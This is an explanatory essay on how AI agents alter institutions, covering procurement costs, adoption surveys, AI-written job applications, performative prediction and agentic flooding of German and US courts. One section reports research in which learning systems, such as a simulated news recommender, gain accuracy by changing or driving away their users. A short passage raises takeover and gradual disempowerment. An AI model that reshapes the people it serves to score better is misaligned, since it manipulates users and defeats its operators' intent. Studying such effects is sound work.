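# AI agents inside institutions: how they change their surroundings, who gains control and who pays

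## What are AI agents doing inside institutions, and whom does it affect?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, with some freedom to choose how. The tools may be a web browser, an email account, a company's payment software or a programmer's terminal. An agent can do tasks that a chatbot would only give advice about, such as planning a business trip. In Shivam's example in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, the agent goes through the flight confirmations in the traveller's inbox, finds the gaps in the calendar, looks up transport and draws up the schedule.

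Agents vary widely in how much freedom they have. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe a range from narrow systems that carry out steps in a fixed workflow to general-purpose ones that manage goals across many areas of life. They prefer to think of agents as delegates rather than tools, partly because one user can run many at once, which is more like directing a workforce than owning a better machine.

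An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people act together, such as a court, a firm, a market or a software project. AI agents now file complaints, buy goods, write software and make decisions inside institutions. People designed nearly everything the agents encounter there for other people, such as the complaint form, the price list and the custom of phoning before a visit. These rules, records, websites, prices and habits are the agent's surroundings, and its actions can change them.

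### An order for cardboard boxes

A hypothetical firm makes kitchen mixers and buys cardboard boxes every month. Two buyers used to order the boxes by telephone. They asked three box makers for a price, haggled a little, and usually went back to the one that delivered on time. Then the firm gives the job to an AI agent. The purchasing manager tells it to keep six weeks of boxes in stock, pay as little as possible, and check with her before committing more than £5,000.

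The firm is the agent's principal, the person or body the agent acts for. It is also the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. These can be different parties. If a council offers residents an agent for filling in housing forms, the council is the deployer and each resident is the principal. The provider is the company that builds or runs the model behind the agent, and here it charges the firm for each use.

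A box maker's clerk takes about forty minutes to price an order, so three quotes took the suppliers two hours in total. The firm's agent requests quotes from twelve makers, because each extra request costs the firm almost nothing, and a round of quotes now takes eight hours of clerks' time. At £25 an hour, the suppliers' combined cost has risen from £50 to £200.

Suppose the extra competition lowers the price by £120, the firm saves three hours of a buyer's time (worth £75 if the buyer has something equally useful to do instead), and the agent costs £5 to run. The firm is £190 better off. The box makers are £270 worse off, because the winner receives £120 less and the clerks' extra hours cost £150. The provider receives £5. Together, the parties are £75 worse off, although the firm, which made the decision, gained.

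The £120 is a transfer from one business to another. The £150 is an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than those who decide to incur it. The overall result would be better if one of the nine newly invited makers had an idle machine and could produce the boxes for less than the old supplier. If it could produce them for £75 less, the round would break even. So wider searching by agents can be worth its cost to everyone as a whole, but the firm has no reason to check whether it is, because the clerks' hours never appear in its accounts.

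A jam maker who buys two hundred boxes a year from one of the same suppliers is also affected. She used to get a price the day she called, but now she waits longer because the supplier's clerk has a queue of requests from AI purchasing agents. She is a third party, meaning someone affected by an agent's action who neither chose nor directed it. The box makers are third parties too, and so are the two buyers, unless they had a say in using the agents.

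Each of these people and companies has something to gain as well as something to lose.

| Party | May gain | May lose |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Cheaper boxes and fewer hours spent on buying | Its own knowledge of the suppliers, and the ability to buy without the agent |
| The provider | Fees and, if the contract allows it, records of what firms pay | Customers, if the agent signs bad contracts |
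| The box makers | Orders from firms that would never have rung them | Unpaid quoting time, part of their margin, the value of a good reputation with a buyer |
| The two buyers | Relief from routine calls | Their jobs, or the part of the job that called for judgement |
| The jam maker | Lower prices, if the competition reaches small orders | Days of waiting, and perhaps a fee for quotes meant to deter agents |

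Suppliers can use agents too. If a box maker installs a sales agent, it and the buyer's agent settle the price between them. Sharp and colleagues argue that a gap in capability between the agents could lead directly to a worse deal for the weaker side. They add that an aggressive disposition may help an agent in a negotiation but hurt it in customer service. They acknowledge that much of this is projection, because agents of this kind are not yet widely used.

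*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, found that only 2% of firms reported AI-related job cuts. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help workers with tasks. Firms that used AI in more of their business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report cuts, though this is a correlation and the survey covered all kinds of AI. Because the mixer firm has handed over a whole function, the low average may understate the risk to its two buyers' jobs.

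### Power over a decision, power over the rules, and income

People arguing about who benefits from agents often confuse power over one decision, power over the rules, and income. Power over one decision is the ability to choose, for example, who gets this month's box order. Power over the rules is the ability to determine how all such orders are made, including the £5,000 limit, which suppliers may bid, and whether a record of late deliveries is weighed against a low price. Income is the money each party ends up with.

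Making decisions and setting the rules that shape them can easily fall to different parties. A purchasing manager who lets the agent pick every supplier, but writes its instructions and rewrites them when she dislikes the results, has given up dozens of decisions and still sets the rules. Another manager may choose and sign each order herself from a shortlist of two that the agent drew up. If the provider's latest update has made the agent weigh price more heavily than punctuality, she still makes the decision, but a rule that shapes it has changed without her involvement.

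Income and either kind of power can move in opposite directions. A box maker who wins more orders through an automated bidding system earns more but may have no say over how the system ranks bids. A provider could offer its agent for free and earn nothing from it for a while, yet one change to the model would alter how thousands of firms buy. Sharp and colleagues say that the owners of cloud services, software platforms and payment systems also have this sort of influence, because their terms of access determine what an agent can do for its user.

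Most of the available statistics cover use, employment and output. They help somewhat in judging income, less in judging who makes decisions, and hardly at all in judging who sets the rules.

### How far agents had spread by late 2026

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had risen to 24.2% by the round of 19 October to 1 November, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

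That last figure needs care because the survey's wording had just changed. An executive order required the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions, and in the same round the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the rise. The 24.6% from the previous round, which used the old wording, is probably safer to quote. Long-term trends are affected more by an earlier change. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", so answers from before and after that date are not comparable, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

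Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October 2026 and found AI in use at 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees, against 21.1% of firms with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when each firm is weighted by the size of its workforce.

Other surveys produce far higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms were using AI, which can include very light use. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

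It is also a poor measure of agent use, since a firm counts if it has a chatbot draft an advertisement. Between 10 and 24 August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and asked separately about agents. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI. Only 18% of those users had adopted agentic AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. That is roughly 15% of all the owners surveyed, and graduates of a business programme are unlikely to be typical of small-business owners.

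Large companies are further along. McKinsey, the consultancy, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, which roughly means extending them beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the survey online between 4 May and 8 June, and 36% of them worked for organisations of that size. The 40% is therefore based on about 620 people, each describing their own employer. A company can count as scaling agents even if most of its staff never work with one, and the shares within any one department are much lower. Among respondents from firms of all sizes, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

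AI laboratories use agents in their own research, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a measure of how much. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method, and Campbell (2026) reported the August result on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Michael Sellitto, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy, says the share was about zero at the start of the year and 3% by March. He was still citing 26% on 3 December.

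Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% depends on the company's judgement twice over. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check, but of development speed, by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it allowed several readings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the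 most important contributions to training a model on its own.

For private individuals, the change came mostly in the second half of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, the competition campaigner Max von Thun lists its rivals: OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok Bot from SpaceX, whose AI business is also called xAI. Several of these companies bundle their agent with platforms people already use.

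These agents keep working when their owner is doing something else. Gemini Spark can keep running in Google's cloud when the user's device is off, and one of OpenAI's dots can now operate several of its owner's computers, as ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites the best figure for uptake, which is the data company Sensor Tower's count of more than 10 million downloads of the Muse app in a little over a month. Muse was then available only in the United States and Canada. Downloads are weak evidence that people delegate tasks to an agent, though, because an agent without access to a calendar or a payment card can do little more than chat.

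### Four questions

All of these organisations count users or their output, but not the box makers' unpaid hours or the jam maker's lost days, which depend on how the people around an agent respond to it. The first question is therefore how an agent's surroundings change. The box makers might start charging for quotes, shut agents out or buy agents of their own, and each response could affect customers who still use the telephone.

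A second question is whether agents have been integrated into the mixer firm or have taken it over. An agent is integrated if the manager can still redirect, stop or replace it, and the firm can get its boxes some other way in the meantime. In a takeover, someone or something controls the firm's decisions without the consent of the people entitled to give it, and those people cannot regain control. The two may look alike from outside for a long time. Some researchers also worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence through many separate handovers without anyone seizing it.

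Another question is who gains control. It could be the firms that deploy agents, the providers, the platforms that agents must pass through, or ordinary people who could never before afford someone to haggle for them. The last question is who pays. In the example, the suppliers paid first, but they may not keep paying, because they can raise the price of boxes for everyone, including the jam maker, who has no agent.

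## How do agents change the surroundings they work in?

A box maker that starts charging for quotes changes the terms for every buyer, including the jam maker who still asks by phone. Agents can cause changes like this in four ways. They can make an action so easy that people do it far more often than the rules were designed for. They can make good writing so easy to produce that readers stop treating it as a sign of effort or skill. Their forecasts can influence the events they forecast. And people may rebuild their workplaces and records so that software can use them.

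None of these effects requires an agent with goals of its own. The mixer firm's agent lengthens the clerks' queues while doing what the purchasing manager asked. The evidence for these effects varies in quality. Economists have measured what happens in a real labour market when applications and writing take less effort. Most of the work on forecasts is mathematics and simulation. Programmers visibly rebuild their projects for agents, but claims about where that leads still rest on an analogy with biology.

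### When asking costs almost nothing

Many rules work only because using them takes effort. A box maker can offer free quotes to anyone who calls because few people will spend an hour discussing boxes they do not mean to buy, an assumption that could go unstated while every buyer was human.

For the mixer firm, each quote used to take about an hour of a buyer's time, worth £25, so a fourth quote made sense only if it was likely to save at least that much. The agent costs £5 for a round of twelve quotes, or about 42p a quote. The nine extra quotes lower the price of the boxes by £120, or just over £13 per extra quote on average. That is too little to justify an hour of a buyer's time but far more than 42p, so the agent asks all twelve makers every month.

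Each quote takes a maker as much work as before, but a typical maker now prices twelve orders for every one it wins, rather than three. Every request is genuine and no buyer has broken a rule, but free quotes may no longer be profitable. The maker could charge for quotes, limit them, answer regular customers first or hand the pricing to software. A fee or a limit restores some of the friction (the time, effort, fees or checks involved in using a service) that the agent removed, and the jam maker then faces it too. Public offices often have a duty to answer everyone, which leaves them fewer of these options. Some researchers call a surge of agents' requests to such offices "agentic flooding".

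The best measurements come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the company's internal records of about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, posted from January 2021 to July 2024. The average job received 28.9 applications before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 62.7 after it.

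Employers' attention grew much less. Judging by their clicks, they considered about 12 applications per job in the earlier period and 17 in the later one. An application's chance of winning the job fell by more than half.

Easier writing can explain only part of the increase. In the later period, 46% more workers applied, and the average worker sent 23% more applications. Some of the newcomers may have joined because a language model could now write them a passable proposal in English, but the totals do not separate them from people who joined for other reasons. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a similar figure from LinkedIn, which reported 45% more job applications in 2025 than a year earlier. Many people blame generative AI for that rise, but the figure alone cannot prove that AI caused it.

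Freelancer.com already rationed applications in 2023, when workers could send six a month for free, 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. Such a quota limits how many applications each worker sends, but it does not make anyone think harder about which jobs to apply for.

### What a tailored cover letter used to prove

The increase in applications would matter less if employers could still pick out the good ones quickly. They used to do this partly by checking how well each proposal fitted the job.

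In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can judge ability they cannot see directly. They can look for something that able applicants find easier to produce. If a careful programmer needs two minutes to write a proposal that addresses the job, and a careless one would need ten, mostly careful programmers will bother. The proposal works as a signal, even if it isn't useful in itself, because writing it takes some people more effort than others. It stops working if everyone can produce it with a click.

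Galdin and Silbert tested whether proposals had worked like this. They had Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick rate each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and avoided stock phrases. Answers about tailoring counted twice as much as those about good English or relevant experience, and the total ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job page and sending the application.

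Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote higher-scoring ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favored better proposals. An improvement of one standard deviation (roughly, the typical gap between two proposals) raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Proposals worked as a signal even though the average one took less than a minute and a half to write.

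After March 2024, the same gap in quality was worth a price cut of only $14.85, 42% less than before. Higher scores no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals that workers produced with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still see differences in quality, but they had less reason to care about them.

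This comparison has a weakness, because much else changed between 2021 and 2024. Cui and colleagues studied a shorter period and made a clearer comparison. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a button that writes a proposal from the job description, and offered it only to workers on its more expensive membership plans. The researchers followed 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs over eight months and compared workers who had the button with those who did not.

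Using the letter-writing tool made a letter 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved most, which narrowed the gap that employers had relied on. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, since employers could not tell them apart. Workers who never used the tool therefore lost part of the reward for writing a careful letter because others used it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so GPT-4 may have caused some of the decline.

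Employers relied more on workers' past records. The correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. This change may also serve employers poorly, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability among applicants.

It is less clear how much this has harmed hiring. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, largely because applicants who could no longer show their ability had to compete on price. The 19% and 14% come from a simulated market in which proposals carry no information, though people sometimes quote them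 as observed results. In the real market, proposals kept more than half their value.

Cui and colleagues studied the first five months and found no change in the overall number of interviews, hires or completed jobs, or in wages. This is evidence against a quick collapse of the market. It doesn't show whether employers chose worse workers, because different people could have filled the same number of jobs at the same wages.

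Making writing easier need not be harmful everywhere. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing meant to persuade from writing meant to inform, and suggest that a model could help an employer describe a job more fully and find a better match. There is little evidence for that benefit so far. An experiment by Wiles and Horton, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that giving employers AI help with writing job posts led to more posts but not more matches.

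### When a model reads what a model wrote

In the Freelancer.com studies, people chose whom to hire. But an employer with sixty applications may well have a language model read them first, and then the model's preferences can affect who gets hired.

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models prefer model-written text. The researchers gave models pairs of descriptions of a product, a scientific paper or a film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The models chose the item with the model-written description more often than human judges did. If the models had preferred these descriptions only because they were clearer, the human judges should have preferred them just as strongly. But the panel of judges was small, and choosing between two short descriptions is very different from hiring someone.

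If the bias carries over to hiring, tailored letters could again influence employers' decisions without again being good evidence about the applicant. Applicants would have to use a model to get past the employer's model, and someone who wrote well without one would be at a disadvantage.

This kind of bias could also distort research. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals, and it gave AI-written ones an average of 11.88, compared with 5.16 for proposals from before ChatGPT. In a small sample they checked by hand, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring without a language model, by comparing the distinctive words in each letter with those in the job post. They found a similar drop in the value of tailoring to employers, so the central result does not depend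 on scoring by a language model.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts are performative when drivers change their route in response, and share price forecasts are performative when traders act on them. The idea is older than machine learning. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), begins with results by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon from the 1950s.

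Perdomo and colleagues explain the problem with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe the box makers. Suppose that the mixer firm's agent forecasts whether each maker will deliver on time, and that makers with better forecasts get their orders earlier, which makes punctuality easier. Large makers have x = +1 and small ones x = −1. The chance that a maker delivers on time is

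1/2 + (m + e·t)x

and the forecast is

1/2 + t·x.

In this formula, m is how far punctuality would lean towards large makers without the forecast's influence, t is how far the forecast leans towards them, and e is how strongly the forecast affects the result. In this example, m = 0.1 and e = 0.25. If the agent treated all makers the same (t = 0), large ones would be on time 60% of the time and small ones 40%.

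Now the firm trains a model on those records. This gives t = 0.1 and a forecast that large makers will be punctual 60% of the time. But the forecast itself affects the results, and large makers are punctual 62.5% of the time. The firm retrains on the new records and gets t = 0.125, which shifts the results again. Each new t equals m plus e times the old one, so t rises from 0.1 to 0.125, then to 0.131, and settles at m/(1 − e), or about 0.133. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because the forecast matches the results it helps to produce and further retraining changes nothing.

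A stable forecast is still not the one with the smallest error. Averaged over all makers, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is

1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t²

which is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e), or 0.2.

| Forecasting model | t | Forecast for large makers | Large makers actually on time | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the original records | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
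| Retrained until it settles | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Least possible error | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The most accurate model on this measure gives forecasts that are wrong by five percentage points. It exaggerates the difference between large and small makers, which raises the on-time rate of large makers from 63.3% to 65% and lowers that of small makers from 36.7% to 35%. Results closer to certainty are easier to forecast, and this reduces the error by more (0.0047) than the exaggeration adds (0.0025). Accuracy improves because the forecast has made deliveries more predictable, in part by causing small makers to deliver late more often.

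According to the general theorems, retraining settles at a stable point if, roughly, the error measure has a single, well-curved minimum and a small change to the model produces only a limited change in the world. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. When both hold, the stable point is close to the point of least error, as in the example.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, argued that a stable forecast can be far from the best available one, and developed methods that aim directly for the least error. These methods are an improvement for the forecaster, but for the small box makers they would mean a deliberate move from the second row of the table to the third. How far a forecaster can push people, which the 2023 survey studies as performative power, depends on its reach.

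All of this shows what follows if forecasts have a given strength of influence, but not how strong that influence is. In their own test, Perdomo and colleagues used a real data set but modelled people's reactions to the forecasts, so the value of e still has to be measured in each actual market.

### Systems that learn to make their own task easier

Ordinary retraining stops at 0.133 because each round treats the latest records as given. To reach 0.2, a system would have to account for its own influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system could start doing so by accident. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by learning what readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to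 predict.

In one test, a program plays a game in rounds against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point in the current round but gains it a full point in the next. Always cooperating would score best in the long run, but the researchers set the learning method to count only the current round, so the program should learn never to cooperate. With standard training, it almost always behaved as intended.

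That changed when they added population-based training, a method that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happened to cooperate in one round scored better in the next, so the selection kept it and cooperation spread. The scoring rule stayed the same. Larger populations and more frequent selection made the effect more likely.

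Even without selection among copies, Q-learning, a common learning method that estimates the value of each action, settled on mostly cooperating in three of five runs. Its actions were similar from one round to the next, so when it cooperated, it often received the reward from having cooperated just before.

In a simulated news website, seeing an article made a reader more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. In most runs, only one type of reader remained at the end. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones could not learn to improve their accuracy by changing the audience.

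Krueger and colleagues programmed the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It shows that a different training method can make the simulated readers change more, even when the stated objective stays the same. None of the programs needed a plan to reshape its audience. A provider that tries several versions of an agent on live customers and keeps the one with the best results selects in a similar way, although with much noisier data.

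Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so any benefit from a change it causes goes to another learner. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news website.

Language models now affect their own inputs on a larger scale, because companies train later models on data that includes text written by earlier ones. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gambetta and colleagues on how performance and the variety of output can decline from one generation to the next when models train on text they can already predict well. A model might then accurately represent the world as its training data describes it, even though earlier models wrote part of that description.

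### Rebuilding the surroundings for machines

Niche construction is biologists' term for the process by which living things change their surroundings and then live with the results. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) gives the standard examples of beavers building dams and earthworms altering the soil. A dam creates a pond, which can outlast the beavers that made it and influence which traits help beavers survive. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) describes this legacy, which biologists call ecological inheritance, and argues that it does not depend on what the builders are made of. Software that reads and alters shared records could also leave such a legacy.

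People usually build a machine's surroundings to suit it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping, after the robotics term for the space within which a robot can work. His best-known example is the dishwasher. Its designers put a simple machine inside a box that suits it, and the owner stacks the plates where the water will reach them, so the machine doesn't have to scrub plates at a sink as a person would. On this view, machines often succeed because people have simplified their surroundings, which account for much of the machines' apparent skill.

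Programmers now do something similar for coding agents, which write and change software. Many add a text file, often named AGENTS.md, with instructions such as how to run the project's tests or which conventions to follow. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, report that the practice is widespread and that agent developers strongly encourage it, but that nobody had rigorously examined whether it works.

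The benefits seem narrower than that enthusiasm implies. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after the AGENTS.md format, describes a study that recommends using such files for unusual coding practices and testing them before relying on them. When the researchers removed all other documentation from the projects, files written by language models improved agents' performance by 2.7% on average and did better than files written by developers. So these files may help mainly where a project is poorly documented, in which case they would probably help human newcomers too.

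In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) extend niche construction to recent developments in AI agents. Two of the three work for a company, Ekta. They offer the comparison as an analogy and do not measure it. For the analogy to hold in full, the files would have to influence which agents programmers keep, or how providers train the next ones, much as a pond influences which beavers survive. Both are plausible, but so far the evidence shows only that people adapt their projects to agents, not that those changes affect the agents in turn.

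Better agents might also make this rebuilding less necessary, because an agent that can read an ordinary website or hold a telephone conversation doesn't need a separate interface. But a structured order form is cheaper and more reliable for software than a conversation, so a business with many automated customers has a reason to provide one, as some website owners already do for agents.

Suppose the box makers take this route. They publish their prices in a format agents can read, accept orders the same way, and no longer need clerks to answer the telephone. The eight hours of quoting shrink to almost nothing, which removes the largest cost in the original example. The jam maker must now learn to use the form or find an agent of her own. The mixer firm can still cancel its agent at any time, but its buyers would then find nobody to answer their calls.

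## What happens when citizens' agents meet public services?

A court or a benefits office usually has to deal with everyone who applies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. Its definition of services includes lawsuits, public consultations and freedom-of-information requests (requests for official documents).

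They also use "agent" broadly, to include an ordinary chatbot that can search the web. In almost all of their cases, people had a chatbot write something and then sent it in by hand. The evidence does not yet include agents that navigate government websites on their own, so the flooding seen so far comes mostly from chatbots making it easier to write.

### The effort that agents remove

Researchers in public administration divide the burden of dealing with government into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the work of finding out which services exist, what the rules mean and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, writing in legal language, collecting documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs include the stress of explaining the same problem to official after official and not knowing what will happen next.

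A chatbot can already reduce the first two by explaining a benefits letter in plain language and drafting the appeal. Schmitz and colleagues expect agents with more tools to fetch supporting documents, track deadlines and make follow-up calls, which would also reduce the third.

People are more likely to apply when applying takes less effort, with or without AI. After Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports to the city rose by 33%. Agents may also make an applicant's case more convincingly and so increase what the applicant can expect to gain. Companies that take a share of each payout then have a reason to submit claims in bulk, as some already do for delayed flights.

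### How the researchers found 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues used a language model with web search to list services that AI use might be flooding. It named 2,288 candidates in 12 countries, across 13 areas of government such as tax, health and housing. Models then researched the candidates, and the first author reviewed the results.

Each case had to meet three criteria: a plausible, specific way in which AI made the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted it, and a public statement by officials or a reputable outside source linking the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty candidates met all three, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials made the link in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

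Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases and more complex in 90%, and half the cases showed both changes. Generated text was the main cause in 87% of the cases, though this figure may partly reflect what officials can notice. A twenty-page letter full of stock phrases looks like a chatbot's work, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

The dataset's compilers stress that it cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases include figures for several years, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials' judgements are not fully independent. Officials read the same news about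 AI, and an office that needs more staff has a reason to point to a new source of work.

### Germany's social courts

Some of the most detailed figures come from Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, health insurance and disability. Claimants there pay no court fees and don't have to pay the other side's lawyers if they lose. According to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*, more and more people upload a letter from the job centre to a chatbot and ask whether they can sue, and the chatbot produces a long application for an urgent ruling.

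*Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, by Bindra, cites a survey by a German judges' journal which found that ordinary claims rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%. In the state of Lower Saxony, urgent applications rose by 106%, from 1,495 in the first half of 2025 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). Ordinary claims there rose by 21%. The vice-president of the state's higher social court attributes most of the increase to AI, which in the court's experience often advises people to go to court.

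The gap between 106% and 21% fits her explanation quite well. Growing hardship would probably have raised both kinds of case, while a chatbot that routinely suggests an urgent application would mainly raise the number of urgent cases. But other causes may have contributed. New cases in Berlin rose by 15.6% in 2025, but the increase had begun earlier, according to the Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026), the region's higher social court. Germany has also replaced its main unemployment benefit with a stricter one, as taz has reported, and new rules tend to cause disputes.

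Each application also takes longer to read. Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions of more than 4,000 pages. According to Haufe, the typical AI-written letter contains general remarks on the law and little about the claimant's circumstances, although these cases usually depend on a calculation specific to that person. It often cites rulings that don't exist. Judges still have to read it all, because some of it may be right.

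Urgent applications go to the front of the queue, so people with ordinary claims wait longer, though it is less clear how much longer. The social court in Duisburg also blames AI for a jump in urgent cases in late 2025, but its *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026) shows that its backlog grew by only 4.4% that year and that the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. These figures don't cover the larger increases of 2026.

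Schmitz and colleagues offer a risk matrix of 13 factors for judging which services are at risk. Flooding is more likely where agents are capable and easy to get, where the service readily accepts what they produce, where applying used to take a lot of effort, and where success is worth a lot. It does more damage where the office can't easily expand, where the law requires the office to work on every request, and where the budget is based on many entitled people not applying. The social courts fit most of this description. But the matrix rests largely on theory and earlier surges, and Schmitz and colleagues did not test it against their own cases.

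### Suing without a lawyer in the United States

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases for nearly two decades. Their share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They filed 41,490 cases in 2025, compared with an average of about 23,200 a year before 2023. By May 2026, they had filed another 29,323 that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

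The increase is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and similar cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. It hardly appears in patent or securities cases, which need expert evidence and long preparation. This suggests that the increase happened partly because writing became easier.

Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented people who used AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used a different method to study self-represented plaintiffs' complaints. Excluding complaints on standard forms, it estimated that 13.9% of those filed since generative AI became widely available showed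 signs of AI drafting.

Shah and Levy acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the extra lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that filings began rising in 2021, that households were going into debt, and that in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf. It also points out that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not use legal text. However, Pangram flagged only one of their 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

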